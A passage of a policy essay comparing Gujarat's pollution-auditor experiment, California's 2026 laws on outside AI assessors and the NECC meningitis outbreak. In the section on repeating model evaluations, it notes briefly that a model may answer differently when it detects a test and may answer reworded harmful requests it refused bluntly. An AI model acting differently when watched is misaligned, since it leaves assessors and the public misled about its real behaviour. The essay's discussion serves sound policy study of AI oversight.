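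The removal duty also does not cover most nudify apps, because an app that only returns a picture to its user is not hosting it for others. The EU added a ban on such systems to its AI Act in 2026, but European authorities will have the same trouble with operators outside their territory. U.S. and European authorities may have to pressure the companies these operators depend on, such as app stores, payment services and web hosts, which are easier to identify and have more to lose.

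## The auditors of Gujarat's factories

Many factories in the Indian state of Gujarat must have a private auditor measure their pollution, and the auditors often reported emissions below the legal limit when the true level was above it. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment, begun in 2009, that changed who chose the auditors, who paid them and who checked their work. False reports fell by about 80%, and the dirtiest factories polluted less.

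Complaints could not have replaced the auditors. People downstream may notice that a river smells, but they cannot measure the salts dissolved in it or tell which of several textile mills discharged them.

### Auditors whom the factories paid

The Gujarat Pollution Control Board, the state's environmental regulator, oversees about 20,000 plants. In 1996 the state's High Court introduced audits because inspections seemed to be failing. A plant that could pollute heavily had to hire an audit firm. The firm visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the plant's wastewater and boiler smoke, and sent a report to the plant and the Board.

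The rules included safeguards against favouritism. Auditors needed scientific qualifications and had to get a new certificate every two years, and a firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. An auditor who filed inaccurate reports could lose the certificate, and a plant that submitted no audit risked closure.

But the plants still hired and paid the auditors, which created a conflict of interest. A plant could look for an auditor who would report what it wanted and make payment depend on the result, so a reputation for leniency helped an auditor win business. Prices suggest that auditors did little measuring. Plants reported paying an average of about $480 for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile mill, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost about $800, so an auditor who did one at the average price would have lost about $320.

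Nobody thought the system worked. The Board considered the audits too inaccurate to use and barely reviewed them. Industry went to court to have the audits abolished, arguing in part that the Board never followed them up.

### Four changes for 233 plants

The study covered 473 small and medium-sized plants around Gujarat's two largest cities, Ahmedabad and Surat. Duflo and colleagues picked 233 of them at random for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

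- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900 per plant, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges returned unannounced after a random 20% of the auditors' visits and measured the same pollutants at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks. The colleges audited only a more polluting class of plants, so they did not compete with the auditors they checked.
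- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched those of the colleges. The more accurate half of the auditors received $1,050 per plant, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

The colleges' readings also gave the researchers an estimate of true emissions. Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also visited a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the auditors or passing the results to the Board. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey sampled pollution at 408 of the 473 plants.

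### Readings just below the limit

The auditors' readings and the colleges' readings differed far more under the old system:

| Share of readings | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| All pollutants: within the limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| All pollutants: within the limit, according to colleges | 56% | 62% |
| Particulates: just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
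| Particulates: just below the limit, according to colleges | 19% | 14% |

Auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit under the old system and about 5% under the new one.

Boiler smoke may contain at most 150 milligrams of particulates (small particles) per cubic metre. Auditors under the old system reported nearly three quarters of plants as just below this limit, meaning between 75% and 100% of it, while the colleges found that 59% of the plants exceeded it.

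The colleges would have found the same cluster if it had arisen because plants cleaned their smoke just enough to comply, or because officials set the limit at a level that most plants narrowly met. Plants knew when the auditor was coming and could have run their filters harder that day, so even an honest reading could have been too low. That may explain part of the gap, but hardly why so many readings fell in the same narrow range.

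An auditor who wants to please a client can report 20 milligrams or 140, since both are legal, but 140 is less likely to make an official suspicious. The colleges also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. An auditor who had measured a very clean plant would have had no reason to hide the result, so many auditors probably measured nothing and wrote down a number that would pass. The conflict of interest therefore made the audits unreliable even for plants that obeyed the law.

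Nine audit firms worked under both systems at once in the first year, and 15 did in the second. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when it worked under the new system. The improvement therefore did not come from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones. But it was incomplete, because auditors under the new system still reported far more particulate readings just below the limit than the colleges found.

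### Less pollution from the dirtiest plants

Average pollution in the final survey was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary.) Most of the difference was in wastewater, and the estimated reduction in air pollution was small enough that it could be due to chance. Part of the overall effect came from a few extremely dirty plants under the old system, and it fell to 0.11 when the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings. They preferred the larger figure because those plants had records of violations and other samples from them were also very high.

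The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance. Most of the plants that reduced their pollution had been so far above the limit that they remained above it.

The Board's penalties probably explain this pattern. When its inspectors found pollution at less than 1.5 times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the plant's electricity in fewer than 10% of cases. Above ten times the limit, it did so in more than 70%. F in the deterrence formula was close to zero for a plant slightly over the limit, so an accurate audit gave that plant little reason to change.

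### Which change deserves the credit

The experiment shows that the whole package worked, but it cannot separate the effects of random assignment, central payment and repeat measurement. Every plant under the new system received all three from the start, and the sample was too small to test them one by one.

The bonus began a year later, which provides some separate evidence of its effect. The pollution that auditors reported under the new system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, while reports under the old system stayed flat. This suggests that the bonus made auditors more accurate, but the evidence is not experimental, since nobody chose at random which auditors could earn a bonus. The researchers also explained the formula by applying it to the auditors' first-year readings, and this feedback may account for part of the jump.

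The evidence for repeat measurement alone is more tentative. When the colleges began visiting plants under the old system, auditors whose work had recently been checked became more accurate at those plants, where they had not expected checks before.

Higher pay alone would probably have achieved little. Proper sampling and analysis cost an auditor about $520 more per plant than inventing the numbers, so an unchecked auditor could have kept the higher fee and gone on inventing them. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the package depended on one another. If plants choose their auditors, lenient ones still win clients even when someone checks their readings. If a regulator assigns auditors but lets their fees fall too low, the auditors cannot afford the laboratory work. Although this is an argument rather than a measured result, a regulator that adopts only one of the four changes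 cannot count on the effect of all of them.

### Extra inspections at random

During the same period, the researchers also tested whether the Board's own inspectors could reduce pollution by visiting more often. This second experiment covered 960 plants, including the 473 in the audit study (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*). Half of the 960 plants received extra inspections that the Board had to assign at random. The schedule guaranteed each of these plants one inspection in the first quarter of the year and gave it a 66% chance of another in each later quarter, according to a summary of the same title by J-PAL, a research centre that promotes randomised experiments. The number of inspections more than doubled.

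The plants complied only slightly more often. *Supplement to “The Value of Regulatory Discretion”* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports an estimated effect on pollution close to zero. Letters reminding plants of the limits had no measurable effect either. The extra inspections did not drive plants out of business, since about one in eight closed in each group.

The researchers blame poor targeting for the weak result. When the Board chooses which plants to inspect, half of all plants receive fewer than one inspection a year, while those it expects to be the dirtiest may receive ten. Random visits went mostly to plants that the Board was unlikely to punish severely. In the researchers' simulation, inspections that the Board assigns itself reduce pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones, though the experiment did not measure this directly.

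Repeated visits to one plant can matter because a single inspection may not resolve a problem. In one case from the Board's files, an inspection in September 2008 led to a closure order the following January. The plant installed new equipment, but the Board apparently found it inadequate, and a second closure order followed in May. The Board accepted the plant's changes in June, after four inspections over nine months.

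California's random safety inspections, by contrast, reduced injuries by 9%. One possible reason for the difference is that a plant moderately over the limit in Gujarat had little to fear from an inspector, so raising p did not help where F was low. The Gujarat result does not justify leaving everything to the Board's judgement, because the Board had poor information about pollution. Accurate audits could help it decide where to send its inspectors.

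### What repeat measurements cost

Repeating a fifth of the auditors' visits cost about $180 per plant a year, as Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Online Appendix for “Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors”*, calculate. With three visits per plant, that is 0.6 repeat visits, or $300 each. If an inspection by the regulator costs the same, the yearly bill for 233 plants would be:

| Method | Visits the regulator pays for | Cost |
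|---|---|---|
| Repeating 20% of the auditors' visits | 140 | $42,000 |
| Measuring every plant once | 233 | $70,000 |
| Measuring every plant three times | 699 | $210,000 |

Repeat checks cost the regulator a fifth of what it would pay to do all the measuring itself. But the auditors' fees, at $900 per plant, add another $210,000. Together, the checks and fees cost more than three inspections of every plant. An outside assessor therefore saves the regulator money only if the firms pay the fees, for example through a charge that goes into the central pool. The experiment did not test such a charge, because the researchers raised the money for the pool and the plants paid nothing.

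The researchers also spent about $60,000 on administration over the two years. A regulator that spent as much would pay about $72,000 a year in total, slightly more than it would cost to inspect every plant once. The Board might spend less, since it already has staff who run the audit scheme.

The main advantage of repeat checks is that they target auditors, who are far fewer than plants. In the second year, 27 audit firms worked under the new system, or about nine plants per firm. A firm with nine plants makes 27 visits a year. If the colleges choose each visit independently with a probability of 20%, the chance that they repeat at least one is

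1 − 0.8^27 ≈ 99.8%

For a single plant with three visits, the chance is only 49%. So a regulator that could not watch every plant could still check nearly every auditor each year.

The researchers tentatively estimated the benefit of lower pollution at about $7,300 per plant and the extra costs at $1,250. They based the value of each kilogram of pollution on pollution charges in China and Colombia, and left out the running costs of pollution equipment. More than 60% of the estimated benefit comes from fewer particulates in the air, although the experiment found no clear reduction in air pollution overall. The estimate makes the reform look promising but is too uncertain to show whether it was worth the money.

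### Measurements that a second person can repeat

The colleges could check the auditors because emissions are measured by instrument, in an agreed unit, against a legal limit, and a second person can repeat the measurement at the same chimney the next day. If an auditor reports 140 milligrams and a college finds 300, the two readings can be compared directly. Emissions vary from day to day, so one difference does not prove that the auditor lied, but a consistent difference across many plants and pollutants is hard to explain unless auditors lied.

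Even in Gujarat, the colleges repeated only part of the audit. Auditors also had to describe a plant's pollution controls and recommend improvements, but nobody tested whether that advice got better. As with American charities' articles of incorporation, the check covered only what an outsider could compare with independent evidence. Assessors of AI models often have no agreed unit or limit.

The experiment also lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the colleges might eventually collude with the auditors. They suggest longer assignments where an assessor takes a long time to understand a client, as in financial auditing. Random assignment also requires enough assessors to choose from. In Gujarat, 42 audit firms were working in the first year, and more firms offered to join the new system than the system needed. In a field with only two or three qualified assessors, each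 would soon know most of the firms it might have to judge.

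## California's outside assessors for AI

California has two laws on outside assessors for AI, but neither makes a developer hire one. Governor Gavin Newsom signed both on 9 September 2026. Senate Bill 813 lets a state agency designate organisations that have shown expertise in assessing AI risks, and Assembly Bill 1405 creates a compulsory register of AI auditors. The developer still chooses and pays its assessor, as the factories in Gujarat did before the experiment, and nobody routinely repeats the assessor's work.

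### Designated organisations and registered auditors

Both laws define a covered audit as one that assesses the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs in order to comply with state law. A test of whether a small laboratory's model could help someone make a weapon would probably fall outside this definition, unless a state law required the laboratory to control that risk.

An independent verification organization (IVO) is an AI auditor designated by the Government Operations Agency, which includes the state's Department of Technology. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the final text, which gives the agency until 1 January 2028 to write the application requirements and criteria. An applicant must describe its qualifications and the benchmarks, metrics and methods it proposes to use. The agency must consider whether the applicant:

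- can assess the risks of an AI system in operation, and identify the metrics and methods behind that assessment;
- has staff with enough technical expertise;
- manages its conflicts of interest;
- is free from the control of the company it assesses.

An IVO may take payment from that company at reasonable market rates, provided that the payment does not depend on the result.

Each IVO reports annually to the agency and the Legislature, starting no sooner than 12 months after its designation. The report covers its standards and methods, any changes in governance or funding that affect its independence, and changes to the information in its application. It does not have to include the IVO's findings about any company.

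The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation. These procedures must account for departures from proper standards, false statements, conflicts of interest, missing documentation, cybersecurity lapses and other conduct that casts doubt on an IVO's integrity or competence. The law sets no expiration date for designations.

AB 1405 covers a wider group. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a covered audit without registering, according to the final text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Registration is a simplified filing in which an auditor supplies its contact details, the laws under which it audits, any accreditations, a description of up to 500 words and a standard operating procedure. The agency publishes this information, but the Act does not require it to test an auditor's competence first.

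The Act requires auditors to follow widely recognised industry standards where suitable ones exist. They must give the client a report that covers the results, possible remedies for each deficiency and anything they could not assess, and they must keep the evidence for ten years. They may not audit their own work or a company in which they have an interest that would impair their independence. Licensed accountants can satisfy the rules on reports and independence by following their profession's own rules.

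Anyone may report an auditor's misconduct through the agency's website, and the agency may then investigate. It can remove the auditor from the register after giving notice and a chance to correct the problem. It can also refer the case to the attorney general. The Act itself sets no fine, and the prospect of removal does not deter auditors who never registered.

SB 813 takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Sen. Jerry McNerney's office in *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. But there may be no designated independent verification organization (IVO) until 2028, and until 2029 anyone can sell AI audits in California without registering.

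### Money for the agency

SB 813 contains no appropriation. The January 2026 version would have let the state charge IVOs fees, according to the digests in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), but the final law has no such provision. The agency will have to designate IVOs with its existing budget or with money the Legislature grants later. AB 1405 allows registration fees up to the reasonable cost of running the register, but the agency can spend them only after the Legislature appropriates them. Neither law sets a staffing level.

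*AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (Senate Committee on Appropriations, 2025) reports that the agency estimated costs of $5 million to $10 million a year for an earlier version of the bill, including building the website, managing data and handling complaints. If the final version cost $5 million a year and 50 auditors split the full cost equally, each would owe $100,000. To recover that, a firm with 20 audits a year would have to add $5,000 to each bill, while a specialist with two would have to add $50,000. The agency may set lower fees and pay the rest from the general budget. Otherwise, the fixed cost of registration could drive out the small, specialised auditors that a small developer might want to hire.

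### Legal protection for assessed developers

SB 813 began as a way for developers to avoid liability. Over 18 months, the legal value of an assessment shrank:

| Version | Who would designate assessors | Effect of an assessment in a lawsuit |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Attorney general | A defence to liability, except for intentional misconduct |
| May 2025 | Attorney general | A presumption of reasonable care, which the victim could rebut |
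| January 2026 | New state commission | No special effect |
| July 2026 | State agency, using a commission's criteria | Relevant but not conclusive |
| September 2026 (final) | Government Operations Agency | Relevant but not conclusive |

The March 2025 version of the bill would have let private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" certify AI models and applications. If a certified product injured someone or damaged property, its certificate would have been a defence. The certifier would have decided whether a firm took due care, a decision that Shavell's negligence rule leaves to a court. The attorney general could not have changed the certifier's plan for making that decision.

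The Senate Judiciary Committee's staff analysis, *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), objected that immunity removes a reason to be careful and leaves injured people to bear the loss. Fathom, the organisation that sponsored the bill, hoped to become a certifier and told the committee that probably only a handful of organisations were qualified. Twenty-one individuals supported this version of the bill. Its opponents included the California Chamber of Commerce and the Consumer Attorneys of California.

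The committee approved SB 813 with amendments by a vote of 10–0. The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes the amended bill, under which certification created only a presumption of reasonable care that a victim could overcome with evidence. The bill stalled in May 2025. It returned in January 2026 with a state commission and without the presumption, and passed the Senate 31–7, according to FastDemocracy's *SB 813* (2026).

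By the summer, SB 813 called for a seven-member commission to write two sets of standards, one for minimum compliance with state law and a stricter one for developers that wanted to show they did more. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) lists AI safety, privacy and children's groups among the supporters. TechNet, a technology trade association, complained of a growing patchwork of state rules, and the Chamber of Commerce doubted that seven people could understand AI in every industry. The committee's amendments added a clause making an audit relevant but not conclusive in court.

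Amendments on 24 August removed the commission and both sets of standards. The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade group, welcomed this but still opposed the bill. It warned that companies might feel obliged to buy "voluntary" audits for use in court, and wanted the law to state that lacking an audit could not be used to prove negligence. The final text rules out liability *solely* for failing to follow a standard, so a victim's lawyer could apparently still argue that a careful developer would have had an audit. OpenAI, a member of the alliance, nevertheless called the two laws a step in the right direction on the day they were signed, CIO Dive reported.

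In 2025, industry groups opposing AB 1405 called audits premature because standards and qualified auditors did not exist. In 2026, the software alliance called it premature to designate auditors because California had not decided which uses of AI needed an audit. Both concerns are reasonable, but a state that waited for both to be resolved might never start. The Assembly committee found in July 2026 that no California law yet required an independent AI audit, although earlier drafts of several bills had included the requirement. Illinois, by contrast, made audits compulsory for large developers.

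### Regulatory markets

The California scheme resembles a proposal in *Regulatory Markets* (2023) by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic. A government would decide what outcomes it wanted, license private regulators and require each company to hire one. The private regulators would compete to find cheaper and better ways of achieving those outcomes. The government would supervise only the private regulators, and because there would be far fewer of them than companies, a small staff might be enough.

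Omidyar Network (2026), a philanthropic and investment organisation, supported both California bills. In June it described them to the Legislature in much the same terms, saying that the state sets the outcomes and independent experts verify them. The August amendments removed the standards and, with them, the state's role in setting outcomes. The final law keeps a form of licensing but does not require companies to buy anything.

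The main objection to regulatory markets is that private regulators would compete to be lenient, as auditors did in Gujarat. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to prevent this by checking whether regulators achieve the required results and withdrawing licences from those that don't.

Judging assessors by their clients' accidents works poorly when accidents are rare. Suppose two assessors have 20 clients each. The careful assessor's clients each have a 0.2% chance of a serious accident in a year, and the lenient assessor's clients each have a 1% chance. Over five years, the lenient assessor has a 37% chance of seeing no accidents (0.99^100), while the careful one has an 18% chance of seeing at least one. A government that withdrew licences after an accident would often punish the wrong assessor. These figures also assume that the government could trace every accident to a model.

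The 2025 versions of SB 813 would have let the attorney general revoke an assessor's designation if a product it certified caused significant harm. The final law does not list harm among the matters the agency must consider, though the agency could treat an accident as evidence of incompetence.

### The Gujarat remedies in California

A Californian developer picks its own auditor, whereas the Gujarat researchers assigned each auditor at random. The developer can also replace an auditor whose report it dislikes. Because the report goes to the developer, customers and later auditors may never learn that it exists. Gujarat's old system limited auditors to three years with one client, and California has no such limit.

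A central pool paid the Gujarat auditors a flat fee. California lets the developer pay its assessor but bans payment that depends on the result. The ban prevents a developer from explicitly buying a favorable assessment, but an assessor could still be lenient in the hope of being hired again the next year. According to the Assembly committee, Anthropic has proposed that governments fund evaluators or arrange pooled funding, which would be closer to what Gujarat did.

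AB 1405's rules on auditors taking jobs with their clients have become weaker. The 2025 version barred an auditor from working for a client within 12 months of completing an audit. The final version bars individuals from seeking or accepting a job with the client only while they are taking part in the audit.

Neither law provides for repeat checks like those in Gujarat, where engineering colleges repeated a fifth of the auditors' visits. Without such checks, the state has no measure of accuracy on which to base an auditor's pay. The requirement to keep evidence for ten years would help an official who wanted to re-examine an audit, but AB 1405 is designed for investigations that begin with a report of misconduct.

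Few people are in a position to make such a report. A developer has little reason to complain about an audit that is too lenient, and outsiders generally do not see the audit report. That leaves the auditor's own employees, whom the Act protects against retaliation. The agency may adopt further professional standards and regulations under AB 1405, so it could perhaps require repeat checks or limit how long an auditor serves one client, though it would need money to enforce such rules.

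### What a small developer would pay and gain

Neither law sets a price for an assessment. The European Commission estimated in 2021 that verifying a high-risk system would cost 3,000 to 7,500 euros, but that estimate was for a different law and a fairly cheap product. In a rough calculation with invented figures, three people working on an audit for two weeks at $150 an hour each would cost $36,000, before any registration fees that the auditor passes on. A start-up with revenue of a few million dollars could pay that, but a university laboratory with no revenue would need a grant.

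The legal benefit might be worth much less to a small firm. Suppose a developer has a 2% chance each year of a lawsuit large enough to ruin it, and an audit lowers its chance of losing such a case from 50% to 30%. If the firm has $500,000 in assets, the audit saves it an expected $2,000 a year:

0.02 × (0.50 − 0.30) × 500,000 = 2,000

A firm with $50 million at stake would save $200,000 and might buy the audit for that saving alone. A voluntary scheme that rewards audits mainly through the courts will therefore attract large firms sooner than small ones, regardless of which are more dangerous. The original defence to liability would have been worth more, but it also could not have saved a firm more than the firm had at stake.

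An audit can also create evidence against the developer. The report must describe each deficiency and, where appropriate, how to correct it. A company with 15 employees might prefer not to learn of a deficiency it cannot afford to correct, because if somebody is later harmed, the victim's lawyer may be able to obtain the report.

Customers may give developers a better reason to buy an audit. An employer choosing between two hiring tools might prefer the one with an independent report, especially if the developer is unknown. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told CIO Dive that the framework would make businesses more aware of available assessors. SB 813 also directs the agency to accept, where practicable, audits a company has already had done to meet similar requirements, which could save a small developer from paying twice.

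### Repeating a model evaluation

Even if California paid for repeat checks, checking a model evaluation would be harder than measuring a chimney's emissions again. The audits of internal controls that the two laws cover would be the easiest to check, because a second auditor can read the same records and see whether the company ran the tests it said it ran. But those records do not show how the model behaves in practice. Someone has to test the model to find that out.

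Two assessors can test the same model honestly and get different results by chance. If a model gives a dangerous answer to 2% of a certain kind of question, an assessor who asks 100 such questions has a 13% chance of seeing no dangerous answers and a 14% chance of seeing at least four. Asking more questions reduces this problem, but by the formula used earlier for shortlisting rates, two assessors would each need about 2,300 questions to distinguish reliably between a rate of 1% and a rate of 2%. A computer can ask the questions quickly, but if an expert needs five minutes to judge each answer, judging one set takes more than 190 hours and costs about $29,000 at $150 an hour.

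More questions do not help if the assessors used different methods. A model may refuse a blunt request and answer a differently worded one. It may fail at a task on its own but succeed when it can search the internet or run code. The number of attempts also matters. If a model succeeds at a harmful task in 5% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 20 is 64%. Two assessors could both correctly report their findings if one said that the model usually fails and the other said that a persistent user will probably succeed.

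An AI assessor can run a few easy tests, report the results truthfully and conclude that it found no danger. This makes leniency harder to prove than it was in Gujarat, where auditors who wanted to please a client had to report false numbers. SB 813 does little to prevent easy testing, because each applicant proposes its own benchmarks and the state no longer sets a standard.

If a second assessor gets a model to complete a dangerous task that the first reported it could not do, the first report was wrong, whatever the reason. If the second assessor also fails, the model may be safe, or both assessors may have tried too little. Repeat tests could therefore expose some lenient assessors, provided the testers have enough skill and time to look for failures the first team missed.

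They would also need the same model. A developer may change its model, filters or instructions between the two tests, so a different result may reflect a different product. AB 1405 requires the auditor to keep the evidence for its findings, but does not expressly require anyone to keep a copy of the model. This is less of a problem with open-weight models, since anyone can download the version the first assessor tested.

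A model may behave differently when someone tests it. An assessor can use an ordinary customer account without telling the developer, much as Gujarat's colleges arrived unannounced. But the questions may still resemble a test, and a model that detects this may answer more cautiously than it would with a customer. The assessor could compare the test answers with records of ordinary use, but only the developer or its customers have those records, which may contain private conversations.

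## The New England Compounding Center: a small firm whose harm fell in other states

In 2012, the New England Compounding Center (NECC), a pharmacy in Massachusetts, shipped steroid injections contaminated with mould to clinics in 23 states, and more than 750 people fell ill. Regulators had already received complaints about NECC from seven other states, inspected it several times and made it hire an outside assessor.

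A compounding pharmacy mixes medicines for patients whose needs standard products don't meet, such as a child who needs a liquid version of a drug that comes only as a pill. In April 2002, NECC's co-owner and chief pharmacist, Barry Cadden, told inspectors that he had eight employees and made all the sterile products himself. NECC was then licensed to sell in about a dozen states, and by 2012 it could ship to at least 45.

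### Counting the ill and the dead

The contaminated drug was methylprednisolone acetate, which doctors inject near the spine or into a joint to relieve pain. NECC made three contaminated batches between 21 May and 10 August 2012. *Estimated Deaths and Illnesses Averted During Fungal Meningitis Outbreak* (Smith, Derado and colleagues, 2015) reports that they comprised 17,675 vials and that 13,534 people may have received an injection from them. Many vials held more than one dose, although some official accounts call the vials "doses". The vials contained 29,641 millilitres in all, and a typical injection used one millilitre.

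The reported number of victims rose over time. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *The Fungal Meningitis Outbreak* (2012), a staff memorandum for a hearing, gives 438 people sickened and 32 dead by 9 November 2012. Five days later, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) reported 461 cases and 32 deaths. Pharmaceutical Processing World's *FDA Had Many Complaints on Massachusetts Pharmacy* (2013) gives 53 deaths by the following April. A year after the outbreak, CDC (2013) put the totals at 751 cases and 64 deaths. The cases were in 20 states, not including Massachusetts.

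*Notes from the Field* (McCotter, Smith and colleagues) later added two cases, including a patient who developed meningitis 26 months after the injection, possibly for another reason. The paper also shows that the death toll may include people who died of something else. Of 455 patients followed for a year, 35 died, 24 of them from the infection. Counts that include only meningitis and stroke are much lower, at 391 cases, because many patients had infections only near the spine or in a joint.

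### Fourteen years of warnings

The Massachusetts Board of Registration in Pharmacy licensed NECC in 1998. Massachusetts law allowed the firm to compound a drug only for a named patient with a prescription. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drug manufacturers nationally, first inspected it in 2002. The table combines the House memorandum with Senate HELP Committee's *The New England Compounding Center and the Meningitis Outbreak of 2012* (2012):

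| Year | What regulators learned | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | NECC was sending doctors blank prescription forms | The board issued a private warning |
| 2001 | Idaho complained about NECC's marketing | No recorded discipline |
| 2002 | Patients fell ill after injections of two NECC steroids; Nevada complained about unapproved drugs | FDA and the board inspected NECC together |
| 2003 | FDA concluded that NECC's steroids had sterility and strength problems | FDA left the matter to the board |
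| 2004 | Complaints came from Texas, South Dakota, Iowa and Wisconsin; inspectors found 189 vials of an unapproved dye | The board sent three advisory letters and proposed a public reprimand, which NECC refused |
| 2006 | An outside assessor found serious faults, then improvement | The board closed the case; FDA sent a warning letter about its 2004 inspection |
| 2008 | NECC had disputed the warning letter | FDA repeated the warning and mentioned a future inspection |
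| 2011 | Colorado ordered NECC to stop supplying drugs without patients' prescriptions | FDA staff received the order but apparently did not tell Massachusetts |
| 2012 | Colorado told Massachusetts that NECC was still doing it | The board's director opened no investigation |

The 2002 illnesses closely resembled those of 2012. Two patients at a hospital in Rochester, New York, developed meningitis-like symptoms after injections of the same steroid. FDA later tested vials from a different lot at the hospital and found bacteria in nearly a third of them. Cadden told inspectors that he had recalled the drug, received 500 to 600 vials back and tested one, which was clean. If a tenth of the vials had been contaminated, testing one would have missed the problem 90% of the time, compared with 12% for testing 20.

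In September 2004 the board voted for a public reprimand and at least three years' probation. NECC's lawyer replied that publicity would affect its licences in 42 other states and could be fatal to the business. The board refused to change the terms. It had said it would hold a formal hearing if NECC did not accept them, but there is no record of one. Instead, in January 2006, the board signed a private agreement that suspended a one-year probation, provided an outside assessor inspected NECC twice and NECC carried out the assessor's recommendations. The agreement was not reported to the national association of pharmacy boards, so the other states where patients received NECC's drugs had no easy way to learn of it.

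In January 2006 the assessor, Pharmacy Support, Inc., found holes in four of eight gloves, no requirement to wash hands, and floors that nobody had sanitised for three months. In its final report in April, the assessor described great improvement but said that NECC still had to redesign the room where it made sterile drugs. Cadden wrote back that he had never meant the room to be a certified clean room, and promised better ventilation. The board accepted his letters and closed the case.

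Six days after the final report, a jury convicted the assessor's chief executive and chief compliance officer of fraud, in a case that had begun three years earlier. The board later had no detailed record of how the assessor was chosen. The board apparently never gave FDA the assessor's report, but Cadden told FDA in 2007 that an independent expert had confirmed NECC's compliance.

### Colorado's email

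On 17 July 2012, a Colorado inspector on a routine hospital visit found NECC drugs that were not for named patients, which violated the state's 2011 order. On 26 July the inspector emailed the evidence to James Coffey, the director of the Massachusetts board, and asked whether Massachusetts allowed the practice. Coffey answered the next day that the board would respond "as soon as possible". He forwarded the message to the board's lawyer and several other officials, including past inspectors of NECC, but no investigation followed.

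The email came to light that autumn because congressional investigators had requested documents. Massachusetts dismissed Coffey and put the lawyer on leave. The health department said in November it had no evidence that staff had told board members about the complaint.

A quick response could have prevented some of the harm. NECC made the third contaminated lot on 10 August, 15 days after the email, and Smith and colleagues estimate that clinics used about 4,000 millilitres of it, or roughly 4,000 injections. If Massachusetts had stopped production within two weeks, nobody would have received those injections. But NECC had already made the other two lots, which supplied about 22,500 millilitres. Colorado's complaint was about missing prescriptions, so it gave clinics no reason to throw away vials from those lots.

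### A pharmacy or a manufacturer

States generally regulate pharmacies, and the FDA regulates drug manufacturers. A pharmacy that mixes a cream for one patient clearly falls under state oversight. NECC made drugs in large batches and shipped them across the country, which looked more like manufacturing, but it held a pharmacy licence.

A 1997 federal law set conditions for compounding, including limits on advertising. In April 2002 the Supreme Court struck down the advertising limits as a restriction on free speech. A lower court had held that the other conditions could not stand without them, and the Supreme Court did not address that point, so it was unclear which conditions still applied. FDA responded with guidance on when it would treat a compounder like a manufacturer. It also kept its general powers over contaminated and unapproved drugs.

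FDA also had trouble obtaining records. Its inspectors could enter a retail pharmacy and look at the equipment, but a pharmacy that followed local law did not have to hand over its records. Cadden supplied some documents on the first day of the April 2002 inspection and refused to supply more on the second. The following January he asked the inspectors to put their questions in writing, then did not answer a written request for customers' names. NECC could maintain that it was a pharmacy and so withhold the records FDA needed to establish that it was a manufacturer.

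Officials from FDA and the board met in February 2003 and decided that NECC was a compounder and that the state was better placed to act. FDA's own inspector and her supervisor recommended stopping production until NECC could make its products reliably, and seeking a court injunction if the state would not act. The Senate HELP Committee found no sign that FDA checked what the state did next. That May, NECC wrote to FDA and used the decision to argue that federal manufacturing standards did not apply to it.

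Doubt about NECC's status under federal law does not explain the board's inaction. NECC broke Massachusetts law by filling bulk orders, regardless of its federal status, and the board could suspend or revoke its licence, although it could not impose fines.

The parties in Congress disagreed about how far doubt about its authority excused FDA. Pharmaceutical Processing World reports that FDA kept receiving complaints about NECC from 2007 to 2012, and that it suspended routine inspections of compounding pharmacies in 2011 because its lawyers questioned its authority. Democrats blamed conflicting court decisions, while Republicans pointed out that FDA had inspected about 30 compounders in early 2013 under the same law. The Republicans have the better argument on inspections, but FDA did have trouble getting access to records, and inspectors might have learned little without them.

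### How Tennessee traced the injections

On 18 September 2012, April Pettit, a doctor in Nashville, emailed Tennessee's health department about a patient with fungal meningitis. The disease is extremely rare, especially in people with healthy immune systems, and the patient had recently had a steroid injection in the back. Marion Kainer, who ran the department's programme on infections acquired in health care, asked the hospital linked to the patient's pain clinic to look for other cases. Kainer describes what followed in her Senate testimony, *Pharmacy Compounding* (2012).

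Two days later the hospital reported two more patients with meningitis who had received injections at the same clinic. Investigators visited the clinic on the fourth day and found nothing that could explain the infections. The patients had all received NECC's steroid and a contrast fluid that helps doctors guide the needle. Then a new patient turned up who had not received the suspected contrast fluid and had a different anaesthetist.

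On 25 September, Tennessee asked NECC for a list of the clinics it had supplied, and NECC said it knew of no reports of harm. It recalled the three lots and supplied the list the next day. On 27 September, North Carolina reported a patient who had never been to the Nashville clinic but had received the steroid. This did not prove that the steroid was the cause, because the patient had also received an anaesthetic from the same lot as the clinic's. On 4 October, FDA announced it had found fungus in an unopened vial.

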